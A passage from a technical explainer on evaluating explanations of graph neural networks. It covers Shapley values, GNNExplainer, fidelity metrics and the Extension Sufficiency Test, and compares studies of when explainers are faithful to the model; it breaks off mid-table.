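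Shapley values alone therefore don't distinguish the two models. The difference matters to the account holder because cutting one link would clear the flag only in the both-neighbours model. Removing one neighbour at a time reveals this difference, but in the either-neighbour model it makes both neighbours look unimportant. Covert and colleagues warn that removing inputs one at a time can give near-zero scores to a whole group of correlated inputs that matter together.

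The sufficient part also distinguishes the models, but whether it contains p or q is arbitrary. A simple search starts with both neighbours, removes each in turn, and restores it if the prediction changes, so it ends with whichever neighbour it removes last. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* notes that finding one irreducible sufficient set takes a number of checks linear in the number of inputs, far fewer than exact Shapley values need.

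That count relies on the paper's strict definition of sufficiency, under which adding inputs to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient, but in a GNN it can. In the earlier fraud example, three neighbours contributed +3 (r), +2 (s) and −4 (t), and the model predicted fraud when the total was positive. A single pass that tries to remove r, s and t in that order keeps r and s, because removing either one while t is present changes the prediction, even though r alone is enough once t is gone.

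GNNExplainer may not find the smallest part either. Suppose its edge weights $\omega_p$ and $\omega_q$ give the either-neighbour model a score of $-4 + 8(\omega_p + \omega_q - \omega_p\omega_q)$, which a sigmoid turns into a probability. With the penalties from the earlier example, $\alpha = 0.005$ and $\beta = 1$, the loss is 0.023 for one edge and 0.028 for both, so one edge is better. But if the weights start at 0.55 and 0.45, gradient descent raises both towards 1, because each edge still helps while the other is at partial strength. If the explanation is limited to one edge, the choice then depends on small differences left over from the random starting weights.

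An interaction score separates the two models without an arbitrary choice. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, extend the Shapley value to pairs of inputs. With only two inputs, the score for the pair is

$$v(\{p,q\}) - v(\{p\}) - v(\{q\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

The interaction score for the pair is −1 in the either-neighbour model and +1 in the both-neighbours model. The index also gives each neighbour the amount it adds on its own, which is 1 in the either-neighbour model and 0 in the both-neighbours model. The scores still add up to the output: 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 for the either-neighbour model and 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 for the both-neighbours model.

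Muschalik and colleagues explain that a negative interaction indicates redundancy and a positive one indicates that the inputs work together. A value near zero is harder to interpret. *Quantifying redundancies and synergies with measures of inequality* (2024) treats this kind of score as synergy minus redundancy, so the two effects can cancel out.

### Correct explanations that disagree

The same problem arises in models that aren't perfectly symmetrical. Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020), in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, describe a simple program that rates film reviews. It returns 0.9 if a review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. One review contains both "nice" and "very good", so its rating is 0.9.

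| Word | Shapley value | In the smallest sufficient part? |
|---|---|---|
| good | 0.417 | yes |
| nice | 0.367 | no |
| very | 0.116 | yes |

The program never reaches the rule for "nice" in this review, so the sufficient part doesn't include the word. But if "good" were missing, "nice" would keep the rating at 0.7, and "very" would do nothing on its own. The Shapley value averages over such cases, so "nice" gets three times as much credit as "very". Both explanations are correct, but they differ on which two words matter most.

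Neither kind of explanation is always complete. Another program from Camburu and colleagues adds up ratings for a beer's appearance (+1), smell (+0.6) and taste (−0.6). The words about appearance are enough to give the final score of 1, so the smallest sufficient part omits smell and taste, even though the program used them. The Shapley values include all the words but don't clearly show that smell and taste cancel exactly.

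Camburu and colleagues suggest that using both kinds of explanation can give a better understanding of a model. In the film review, together they show that "very good" was enough on its own and that "nice" would have mattered without it. This is a good reason to run two explainers, but the results don't corroborate each other, because neither can be used to confirm what the other adds.

Two subgraph explainers can also disagree and both be correct. *SliceGX* (2025) calls a subgraph factual if it preserves the prediction by itself, and counterfactual if removing it changes the prediction. In the either-neighbour model, p alone is factual but not counterfactual, while in the both-neighbours model it is counterfactual but not factual.

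Sarpong and Commey argue that when two attribution methods differ, it usually makes no sense to ask which one is correct, because they rest on different assumptions. That is right for the examples above, but some disagreements are due to errors. An explainer is wrong about the model if it credits a node outside the computation graph, as is a sampling estimate that is far from the exact Shapley value it is meant to approximate.

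### How the methods compare

The table compares removing one input at a time, Shapley values, GNNExplainer, and SubgraphX, which combines the two ideas.

| | Single removal | Shapley values | GNNExplainer | SubgraphX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit scored | features, nodes or edges | features, nodes or edges | edges, plus feature columns | connected groups of nodes |
| Sign | positive or negative | positive or negative | none, so evidence against the prediction is lost | one signed score for the whole group |
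| Scores sum to the output | only without interactions | yes, measured from the output with no inputs | no | no |
| Redundant inputs | each can score zero | share the credit | may keep one or several | may keep one or several |
| Interactions | each member gets the full joint effect | members share it equally | affect the mask but have no separate score | count towards the group's score |
| Size limit | none | none, unless the analyst keeps only the top scores | penalty and cut-off | maximum number of nodes |
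| Source of randomness | none | sampled coalitions, if not exact | starting weights and replacement features | sampled coalitions |
| Cost | one run per input, plus one | up to $2^d$ runs, fewer with sampling or shortcuts | usually 100 to 300 optimisation steps | about 100 sampled coalitions per candidate |

Redundancy can make a large group look unimportant under Shapley values too. If any one of ten neighbours is enough to trigger a flag, each gets a score of 0.1. An analyst who reports only scores above 0.2 would report no neighbours, while a sufficient subgraph would contain one.

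### What must match before a comparison

Comparing explainers requires using the same model, output, units and removal rule. If any of these differs, the explanations may differ for that reason alone, and a match is hard to interpret.

A study that runs SHAP on a tabular model and GNNExplainer on a graph model compares two models as well as two explainers. If both explainers identify large payments as important, the models may have learned a similar pattern, but this agreement does not confirm either explanation.

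The output can be a class label, a probability or a logit, which is the score the model converts to a probability. Muschalik and colleagues explain logits because contributions add up naturally on that scale. The choice of output changes the Shapley values in the fraud example, where the logit is the sum of the three contributions and the label is 1 if the probability of fraud exceeds one half.

| Neighbour | Logit | Probability | Class label |
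|---|---|---|---|
| r | 3 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| s | 2 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| t | −4 | −0.49 | −0.33 |

Neighbour t has the largest score in absolute value for the logit and the probability, but the smallest for the label. Neighbours r and s also have equal scores for the label, because either alone is enough for a fraud label. The choice between logit and probability matters less when selecting a subgraph. In a two-class model the probability rises whenever the logit does, so the best subgraph of a given size is the same for both.

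The two explainers also usually differ in how they remove parts of the input. GNNExplainer weakens the messages that cross an edge, while SHAP on node features usually replaces feature values with values from other cases. Even a Shapley method that scores edges, such as *TN-SHAP-G* (2026), removes each excluded edge completely instead of weakening it.

Explainers also need to be checked for random variation between runs. *Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues, 2026) does this by running each explainer repeatedly on the same input and model and comparing the results. On its scale, where 1 means identical, two runs that keep only p and only q respectively would score 0.29, although both are correct for the either-neighbour model. An explainer whose results vary this much between runs can't be expected to match another explainer closely.

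### Features, edges and nodes

SHAP on node features and GNNExplainer's edge mask score different units. SHAP may rank payment amount above account age, while GNNExplainer ranks the link to one account above the link to another. The two lists have no items in common, so we can't check whether they agree until we convert one into the other.

GNNExplainer's feature mask doesn't solve this problem, because Ying and colleagues use a single mask for all the nodes in the explanation. The mask shows which column matters, but not which node's value in that column matters. GraphSVX scores only the target node's own features. In the first bank example, with a baseline of zero, all of account A's score comes from the disputed-payments column, but none of it comes from A's own value in that column. A paper could report either result as the importance of disputed payments.

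Nerini and colleagues avoid mixing these units by evaluating edge scores and feature scores separately. Comparing structural explainers still requires converting scores, because some explainers score nodes and others score edges. Longa and colleagues compared 12 explainers and list six of each type.

Even when both explainers score edges, turning Shapley values into a subgraph requires a rule. Akkas recommends ranking edges by absolute value, since an edge with a negative score can also be important. In the fraud example, the top two edges under this rule are t and r, while GNNExplainer keeps r and s. Ranking only by positive scores would select r and s, so the conversion rule alone determines whether the explainers agree completely or share just one edge.

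Converting edge scores to node scores loses more information. *Evaluating Neighbor Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) assigns each of PGExplainer's edge scores to the node that sends the message, on the assumption that an important message comes from an important node. *Illuminati* (2023), which explains graph models used in cybersecurity, describes taking the geometric mean of a node's outgoing edge scores. It then combines outgoing and incoming messages separately, because the simpler rule ignores interactions between nodes.

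The choice between these rules can reverse a ranking. Suppose one node has outgoing edges with scores of 0.9 and 0.1, and another has a single edge with a score of 0.6. The node with two edges ranks first under summing (1.0 to 0.6), but second under averaging (0.5 to 0.6) and under the root of the product (0.3 to 0.6). Summing also favours nodes with many edges, and it cancels scores of +0.5 and −0.5 to zero even if both edges strongly affected the prediction.

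Another problem with summing Shapley values is that the sum of a node's edge scores is generally not the node's own Shapley value. Suppose any one of three edges is enough to trigger a flag, and two of them come from node a and one from node b. Each edge scores 1/3, so summing gives a 2/3 and b 1/3. If the players are nodes instead, and removing a node deletes its edges, either node is enough to trigger the flag, so each scores 1/2. Summing the edge scores makes a look twice as important as b, although removing either one would have the same effect on the model's output.

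Covert and colleagues discuss an alternative, the Banzhaf value, which averages an input's marginal contribution over all subsets, weighting them equally. Merging two players into one preserves the sum of their Banzhaf values. In this example each edge scores 1/4, so a's two edges total 1/2, which is also a's score as a single player. However, Banzhaf values don't generally add up to the model's output.

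If the edge mask never covered the target's own features, no rule for combining edge scores can recover their influence. To compare two explainers at the node level, it is safer to have both score nodes from the start. *Evaluating Neighbor Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* adapts GNNExplainer in this way by learning a mask over nodes instead of edges.

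## Testing whether an explanation is faithful to the model

To test whether an explanation is faithful, the analyst changes the graph in a way that should, or should not, affect the prediction if the explanation is right, and then runs the model on the changed graph to check. Comparing two explainers doesn't require running the model on either explanation.

### Keeping the explanation or removing it

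The most widely used tests are Fid+ and Fid−, short for fidelity plus and fidelity minus. Fid+ deletes the explanation from the graph and measures how far the probability of the predicted class falls. Fid− deletes everything except the explanation and measures the same fall. For $N$ graphs $G_i$ with explanations $R_i$,

$$\mathrm{Fid}_+ = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[P_i(G_i) - P_i(G_i \setminus R_i)\bigr], \qquad \mathrm{Fid}_- = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[P_i(G_i) - P_i(R_i)\bigr]$$

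where $P_i$ is the probability of the class that the model originally predicted for $G_i$. A good explanation has a high Fid+, because the prediction fails without it, and a low Fid−, because the prediction survives on it alone.

In the earlier fraud example, neighbours r, s and t contribute +3, +2 and −4, and the model gives a 0.731 probability of fraud.

| Explanation | Probability with only the explanation | Probability without it | Fid− | Fid+ |
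|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0.953 | 0.119 | −0.222 | 0.612 |
| r and s | 0.993 | 0.018 | −0.262 | 0.713 |
| r and t | 0.269 | 0.881 | 0.462 | −0.150 |
| r, s and t | 0.731 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.231 |

The pair r and s does best on both measures, but it leads on Fid− because keeping only r and s makes the model more confident than it was with the whole graph. The difference is therefore negative, and a lower score counts as better. In some versions of Fid−, which use the absolute difference, the whole graph comes first with a score of zero, and r alone beats r and s. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for graph explainers, points out that the full input is always a faithful explanation, so a Fid− score means little unless the study also reports the explanation's size.

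In their 2020 survey, Yuan and colleagues also define accuracy versions, which count only changes of label. On these, r alone scores the same as r and s together, because keeping either explanation preserves the fraud label and removing either one changes it. Yuan and colleagues describe the probability version as more sensitive.

Fid− estimates sufficiency and Fid+ estimates necessity. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) strictly defines both. An explanation is strictly sufficient if no change to the rest of the graph alters the output, and strictly necessary if every change to the explanation alters it. In practice, they scale both estimates from 0 to 1 and take the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower value. An explanation that scores 0.9 for sufficiency and 0.1 for necessity gets 0.18 overall.

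A low necessity score doesn't always count against an explanation. In the earlier model that flags an account if either of two neighbours is present, an explanation containing only one neighbour has a perfect Fid− of 0. Its Fid+ is also 0, the worst possible score, because the other neighbour is still there when the first is removed.

### Graphs unlike any in the training data

Like the Shapley methods that delete nodes, both measures can involve running the model on graphs unlike those it was trained on. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with MUTAG, a set of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations. The accepted explanation for many mutagenic molecules is an NO₂ group, which has only two bonds. To compute Fid−, the analyst has to run the model on those two bonds alone. If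 the prediction changes, the explanation may be wrong, or the model may be behaving erratically because the input is so different from its training data.

Zheng and colleagues propose deleting only a random subset of the edges each time and averaging the results. Their RFid− deletes some of the edges outside the explanation, and RFid+ deletes some of those inside it. If a molecule has 30 bonds and the explanation contains two, the original Fid− deletes the other 28 at once. Deleting each of them with a probability of 10% would remove about three at a time, which leaves something much closer to a molecule. Zheng and colleagues report that their scores agree more closely than the original scores with evaluations against known explanations. But deleting fewer edges also makes the test weaker. If an explanation leaves out one crucial bond, a 10% deletion rate removes that bond in only a tenth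 of the trials.

Another way to avoid unfamiliar inputs is to delete the explanation from all the training graphs, train a new model on what remains, and measure the loss of accuracy. *Zorro* includes this remove-and-retrain test. The new model has learned from reduced graphs, so they are no longer unfamiliar, but it is a different model. If the original relied on one of two redundant neighbours, the new one can learn to use the other without losing accuracy, and the test would wrongly suggest that the first neighbour never mattered. Zheng and colleagues rule out retraining because the aim is to evaluate explanations of a fixed model.

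In *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026) use each explainer's output to guide the training of a new GNN, penalising the new model if it responds to nodes that the explainer marked as irrelevant. They then test the new model on graphs that differ from the training graphs, such as heavier molecules. The explainer's score is the percentage improvement over a GNN trained without guidance, so a rise in accuracy from 0.60 to 0.66 would score 10%. The study covers eight explainers and 11,200 combinations of models and settings.

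This score measures whether the explanation is faithful to the data rather than to the model. If the original model relied on a misleading shortcut, a faithful explainer would identify the shortcut and the guided model would learn it too, so the explainer would score poorly even though its explanation was correct.

### Why the metrics are not interchangeable

Faithfulness metrics differ in which perturbations they apply to the graph and how they measure the effect on the model's output. Azzolin and colleagues prove that, for some models and graphs, changing only the set of perturbations can move an explanation's score across the metric's whole range.

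They also tested LECI, GSAT and CIGA, three GNNs that select their own explanatory subgraphs. One set of perturbations either replaced the rest of the graph with the corresponding part of another graph or deleted random edges. The other only deleted a fixed number of edges from the rest of the graph. The table gives average sufficiency over five training runs, where higher is better.

| Test graphs | Perturbations | LECI | GSAT | CIGA |
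|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training graphs | replacement or deletion | 81 | 78 | 65 |
| Similar to the training graphs | deletion only | 82 | 84 | 73 |
| Different from the training graphs | replacement or deletion | 83 | 76 | 85 |
| Different from the training graphs | deletion only | 88 | 79 | 86 |

The top scorer changes within both pairs of rows, but the margins are only two or three points, and the scores varied by about as much between training runs. The experiment therefore only modestly supports the proof, which shows that large reversals are possible but not how often they occur. Azzolin and colleagues conclude that a bank that certifies its explanations as faithful must disclose which perturbations it used, because otherwise it could choose a set that its explanations pass. This conclusion doesn't depend on how often reversals occur.

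Some metrics also fail to penalize explanations for including irrelevant links. Suppose a one-layer GNN scores the first account in a chain where each account passes messages to the one before it. Only the link from the second account can affect that score. An explanation containing just that link has the same Fid+ as one containing the whole chain, because removing either leaves the first account with no incoming messages. RFid+ has the same weakness, because it deletes the important link with the same probability however many irrelevant links the explanation includes.

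Azzolin and colleagues propose deleting a fixed number of edges from the explanation. If one edge is deleted and only one edge matters, the deletion removes it half the time in an explanation of two edges, but only a tenth of the time in an explanation of ten. They base the number on the average graph size in the dataset, because basing it on each graph's size would give the same explanation different scores in a small graph and a large one. For GSAT, expanding the explanations from the top 30% to the top 90% changed RFid+ only from 18 to 21, while the new measure fell from 54 to 34.

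Perfect faithfulness isn't always a useful goal. Some GNNs are injective, meaning they produce different outputs for different inputs. Any change within the computation graph then changes the output, so a strictly sufficient explanation has to include the whole computation graph. Such an explanation adds nothing to what the user could already infer from the number of layers. Self-explaining GNNs can avoid this problem because their classifier receives only the selected subgraph.

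### Planted motifs

The 2019 tests of GNNExplainer compared its explanations with a motif that the researchers had planted in the graph. The motif provides a definite answer to check against, but it reflects how the researchers made the data, and the model may have learned something else. Faber and colleagues (2021) raised this objection in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*.

One of the paper's examples involves the bias term, a constant that a model adds to its score. Suppose a model has to distinguish graphs containing a house motif from graphs containing a cycle. It could give each graph 4 if it has a cycle and 0 if not, subtract 2, and predict "cycle" when the result is positive. A graph with a house then gets −2 and the correct label, although the model doesn't use the house. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes in its account of the paper that an explainer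 can't find a motif that the model doesn't use. An explainer that highlighted the house anyway would receive a perfect score for a false explanation.

Redundant evidence causes a similar problem. If a graph contains two house motifs and either is enough for the model's prediction, an explainer that returns one has found a sufficient explanation but misses half of the ground truth. The model may also use only part of a motif. If it detects a house by its roof alone, an explainer that correctly returns only the roof scores lower for leaving out the walls.

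Another pitfall is that a poorly trained model may not have learned the motif, in which case the explainer gets a low score because of the model's failure. The last is that if the motif always lies next to the target node, listing the nearest neighbours scores well without using the model.

Faber and colleagues designed three benchmarks, called infection, community and saturation, to avoid these problems. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) offers a graph generator, ShapeGGen, for the same purpose, and reports that leading explainers fail when the correct explanation is large. Zhang and colleagues used ShapeGGen to make graphs with triangles or pentagons, and made the negative examples by deleting one edge from every motif. The two classes are then nearly identical apart from the motif, which leaves the model few shortcuts. A good dataset makes a model more likely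 to use the motif but doesn't guarantee it, so the analyst should break the motif and confirm that the prediction changes before scoring any explainer. The same check would strengthen Higgins and colleagues' comparison of explainers on a planted cancer pathway.

*GInX-Eval* (2023) scores 12 explainers alongside three reference rankings of the edges: a random one, one that puts the planted motif first, and the reverse of that one. If the model uses the motif, a metric should score the motif-first ranking highest and the reversed ranking lowest. A metric that fails this test deserves little trust when it ranks real explainers.

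Researchers have also used planted motifs to validate other metrics. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) measures how often an explanation preserves the prediction on its own and how often removing it changes the prediction. A score combining the two ranked explainers in much the same order as the motif test on three datasets with known motifs. This agreement is encouraging if the models relied on the motifs. If they didn't, both tests may give high scores to the wrong explanation.

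### Randomising the model's weights

A parameter-randomisation check doesn't require a known correct explanation. The analyst replaces the model's trained weights with random ones and runs the explainer again on the same input. If the explanation hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the model learned. For example, a ranking of features by how often they occur would be identical before and after.

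The main difficulty is deciding how much change to expect, because a random model still passes messages along the same edges. In the first bank example, account A has no disputed payments, and B, C and D have 2, 4 and 8. For any weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, A's final score is

$$w_1 w_2\,(2 + 4) + \tfrac{1}{4}\,w_2^2 \cdot 8$$

With a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients therefore gives $2w_1w_2$ to B, $4w_1w_2$ to C and $2w_2^2$ to D. Even if the weights are random, C's score is always twice B's, and A's own feature always gets zero. A perfectly faithful explanation can keep part of its ranking after the weights are randomized, because that part comes from the graph's structure and the input values.

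Passing the check is also weak evidence of faithfulness. An explainer that computed arbitrary scores from the weights would pass, because its scores would change completely when the weights did. The check is most useful for ruling out explainers that ignore the model.

### Explanations that encode the answer

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, tested the metrics on explanations already known to be unfaithful. These came from self-explaining GNNs, which can produce unfaithful explanations even though their classifier receives only the subgraph that their extractor selects.

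In their example, the task is to decide whether a graph has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, both isolated and irrelevant to the task. The extractor counts the red and blue nodes, then passes the violet node to the classifier if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. The classifier has learned to output yes for violet and no for green.

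This model is always right, but its explanations are useless. They attribute the answer to a green or violet node, although every graph contains both. The extractor makes the decision from the red and blue nodes, which never appear in the explanation, and passes it on by encoding it in the explanation.

Azzolin and colleagues prove that this can be an optimal solution. Their theorem assumes that the graph fully determines the label, that the extractor marks each node as either in or out, and that every graph contains an "anchor set" of nodes, one for each class, that can serve as the code. Under these conditions, five designs of self-explaining GNN (GSAT, LRI, CAL, GMT-lin and SMGNN) can reach the lowest possible expected loss with explanations made up only of anchor nodes. A penalty on large explanations doesn't help, since an explanation can hardly be smaller than one node. The code is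 also arbitrary, so another optimal model could use green for yes and violet for no.

The theorem shows that such solutions exist, but not that training will find them. Azzolin and colleagues deliberately trained models to produce these explanations, usually with little or no loss of accuracy, so that they could test the metrics on known failures.

They used four datasets: the coloured graphs, images of handwritten digits converted to graphs, the MUTAG molecules, and sentences from film reviews. The planted explanations included background pixels for the digits and punctuation marks for the reviews. Each metric tested up to 50 changes per graph. A sufficiency metric rejected an explanation if any change to the rest of the graph altered the prediction, and a necessity metric rejected it if any change to the explanation left the prediction the same. Since all the explanations were meant to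 be unfaithful, a good metric should reject most of them. The table gives the percentage rejected, as a range across three model designs.

| Metric | What it changes | Colours | Digits | Molecules | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fid− | deletes the rest of the graph | 12–32 | 65–93 | 21–70 | 8–51 |
| RFid− | deletes random edges from the rest | 0–11 | 99 | 70–75 | 4–14 |
| Suf | replaces the rest with part of another graph | 0–3 | 99 | 99 | 7–14 |
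| Fid+ | deletes the explanation | 15–27 | 38–58 | 4–5 | 9–44 |
| RFid+ | deletes random edges from the explanation | – | 61–75 | 61–65 | – |
| Nec | deletes a fixed number of edges from the explanation | – | 44–55 | 53–57 | – |
| Counterfactual fidelity | alters both parts using the importance scores | 5–50 | 91–95 | 55–69 | 23–42 |
| EST | tries many graphs that contain the explanation | 48–49 | 100 | 94–97 | 49–62 |

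The dashes mark cases where the explanation had no edges to delete. Suf and Nec are the measures from the 2025 paper. The result depends heavily on the data. Suf, for example, detected nearly every false explanation for digits and molecules, but almost none for the coloured graphs.

The coloured graphs also show why existing metrics fail. RFid− deletes edges, which never changes the number of red and blue nodes, so it can't detect the code. Fid− deletes everything except the explanation. If only a green node remains, there are no red or blue nodes, so the extractor treats this as a tie and selects green, and the prediction stays the same. Fid− can catch a violet explanation, because the tie leads to green instead, but a green explanation always passes.

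EST, the Extension Sufficiency Test, is Azzolin and colleagues' proposed solution. It considers every graph $G'$ that contains the explanation $R$ and lies within the original graph $G$, and takes the largest change in the prediction:

$$\mathrm{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\bigl(f(G), f(G')\bigr)$$

Here $f$ is the whole model, including the extractor, and $d$ measures the distance between two predictions. Suppose a graph has three red and two blue nodes, so the explanation is the green node. The graphs tested by EST can include one that keeps both blue nodes and deletes all the red ones. Blue is then in the majority, so the extractor selects violet and the prediction changes, which would not happen if the explanation were sufficient.

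In practice, EST can test only a sample of these graphs, so it can miss a failure. It rejected only about half of the false explanations for the coloured graphs and the reviews. Azzolin and colleagues found that its rejection rate rose to about 65% as they allowed more attempts, while the other metrics either didn't improve or levelled off at about 17%.

EST can also reject a good explanation, because some of the graphs it tries may be unlike any in the training data. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk because they consider deceiving a user worse than raising a false alarm. EST can make the opposite error when an explanation contains too much. If the explanation is the entire graph, EST has nothing to delete and will always pass it. A low EST score therefore supports an explanation only if the explanation is also reasonably small. Computing EST requires only the model's predictions,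 so an analyst could apply it to a GNNExplainer subgraph, although their experiments were on self-explaining models.

False explanations also appeared without being planted when Azzolin and colleagues trained the same designs normally, but with settings that encouraged small explanations. The table lists cases where they describe what the explanations contained.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy (%) | Rejected by EST (%) | Typical explanation |
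|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | DIR | 98.0 | 70 | green and violet nodes |
| Colours | SMGNN | 98.9 | 87 | green and violet nodes |
| Digits | GSAT | 94.7 | 2 | the digit |
| Digits | SMGNN | 86.8 | over 99 | background pixels |
| Molecules | GSAT | 80.6 | 65 | single atoms with little connection to the class |
| Molecules | SMGNN | 77.9 | 75 | single atoms with little connection to the class |
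| Reviews | GSAT | 84.0 | 0 | the whole sentence |
| Reviews | DIR | 82.5 | 50 | punctuation and common words |
| Reviews | SMGNN | 83.0 | 4 | emotional words |

The same design can succeed on one dataset and fail on another. SMGNN picked out emotional words in the reviews but background pixels in the digits. GSAT's perfect result on the reviews reflects EST's blind spot, because GSAT returned the whole sentence. Pushing models to give small explanations probably contributed to some of the failures. When Azzolin and colleagues cut the share of nodes DIR could keep from 50% to 1% on the coloured graphs and from 60% to 10% on the reviews, its accuracy fell by only about two points.

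*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler test for self-explaining GNNs, which is to feed the explanation back into the model and check whether it selects the same edges again. On synthetic graphs with known motifs, the motif edges mostly kept their scores, while the scores of some other edges changed. Tai and colleagues clean up explanations by lowering the score of any edge whose score changes, which adds only 4% to 6% to the computing time. But consistency doesn't prove faithfulness, since the colour model also selects the green node again if that node is fed back in.

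### GNNExplainer compared with gradient methods

*Measuring What Matters* (Nerini and colleagues, 2026) tests how well explanations reflect the model, using about two million explanations from eight explainers and no planted answers. To compute its main faithfulness score, pertinence, for edges, the test deletes them one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the model's output after each deletion. It then repeats this with the edges in random order. Pertinence is the share of steps at which the explainer's order has lowered the output more than the random order has. For features, the test replaces their values with those from a typical case of another class.

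The table gives the average pertinence for five of the eight explainers on node classification. Input × Gradient multiplies each input by the model's gradient for that input.

| Explainer | Features | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| GraphMask | 0.52 | 0.43 |

GNNExplainer nearly matched the best methods on features, but its edge rankings were hardly better than random rankings, which should score about 0.5. Its edge scores were no better when the task was to classify edges (0.54) or predict a number for each node (0.48). This weakness matters because GNNExplainer's main output is a subgraph.

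The exact values need some caution. A step counts as a failure when the explainer's order and the random order lower the output equally, so frequent ties can push even a reasonable explainer below 0.5. Pertinence also depends on the order of the edges, whereas GNNExplainer searches for a good set. If ten edges all receive weights close to 1, their order may reflect little more than the random starting weights, even if the ten are sufficient together.

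Nerini and colleagues argue that the gap arises because gradient methods have access to the model's internal weights, while GNNExplainer relies on random perturbations. That can't be the full explanation, since GNNExplainer uses the model's gradients to adjust its mask. He and Mishne found that GNNExplainer largely ignores the size of the gradients, which seems more relevant because explainers score better on a deletion test when they rank the largest effects first.

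Nerini and colleagues' comparison does not include SubgraphX or PGExplainer. They considered only explainers that score both features and edges, work on all the tasks in the study and have an explicit open-source licence. Their recommendation of Input × Gradient as the default is therefore based only on explainers that met these criteria.

### Criteria that rank the same explanations differently

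*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows how far reasonable criteria can conflict, even when nothing is random. In its example, a model with four features has an output of 20, and removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three candidate explanations score the features differently, and each is best by a different one of three criteria.

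| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Loss when keeping only the top two (lower is better) | Loss when removing the top two (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Infidelity here is the average squared difference between each feature's score and the effect of removing that feature. The other two criteria correspond to Fid− and Fid+. The top explanation's scores match the individual effects exactly, but features 1 and 2 contribute little without the others, so keeping only those two reduces the output to 1. This example uses features, but the same conflict can arise whenever nodes or edges interact.

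Shanklin and colleagues argue that such criteria all require an explanation to be accurate about the model's behaviour. The criteria differ because a list of important features doesn't specify what is being claimed about them. It may mean that the prediction depends on those features, that they are enough to support it, or that their scores predict the effect of changing them. Anyone designing a test has to choose one of these claims, which altered inputs to compare, and how to combine the results.

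On this view, the right criterion depends on the explanation's use. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must state its principal reasons, and official guidance requires those reasons to describe factors the lender actually considered. The rule is meant partly to discourage discrimination and partly to help applicants see where they fell short. Applicants who want to improve need to know which changes would matter, so evidence that the listed factors were enough for a refusal helps them little. An investigator looking for discrimination needs to know about any prohibited factor that influenced the decision, even if other factors mattered more.

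This explains well why Fid+ and Fid− can disagree without either being wrong, but a test can still be carried out incorrectly. If a model changes its answer only because a two-bond molecule is unfamiliar, the score is misleading whatever the purpose. Shanklin and colleagues treat such errors as a separate problem.

### SHAP and measured causal effects

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method for SAE Features* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) compares attribution scores with the effects of direct interventions inside GPT-2 Small, a language model. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the model's internal activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell from these features whether a film review was positive. They then used SHAP, Integrated Gradients and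 a version of Input × Gradient to score each feature's contribution to the probe's output.

To measure causal effects, Xie and Al-Moubayed raised the activity of 116 features, one at a time, and recorded how much each change shifted the language model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful". They compared the resulting ranking with the attribution rankings. With a nonlinear probe, the three attribution methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but SHAP's correlation with the size of the measured effects was only 0.28. Its correlation with their direction (whether a feature favoured "wonderful" or "awful") was −0.16, not statistically distinguishable from zero.

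However, SHAP explained the probe, while the interventions measured effects in the language model. A probe can use a feature that carries information about sentiment even if GPT-2 barely uses it when choosing between those two words. With a linear probe, the SHAP values were exact, but their correlation with the measured effects was still only 0.26 for size and −0.05 for direction. The results are therefore good evidence that an explanation of a probe is a poor guide to the underlying language model, but they don't show that SHAP was unfaithful to the probe.

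Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the change in sentiment came from. In 100 cases they added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, and in another 100 they deleted the one word that carried the sentiment. They checked how well SHAP distinguished randomly chosen features from those whose activity had changed, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SHAP scored 0.79 for additions but 0.52 for deletions, even though the language model's preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletions. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that deleting a word spreads the change over many features, each of which changes too little for SHAP to detect.

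## Measuring agreement between attribution methods

Researchers use several measures of similarity to compare two explainers' results on the same prediction, and the choice of measure can determine whether they report agreement or disagreement.

### One example, opposite verdicts

Suppose three explainers score the same six edges, with positive scores for edges that support the prediction.

| Edge | Explainer A | Explainer B | Explainer C |
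|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | −6 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
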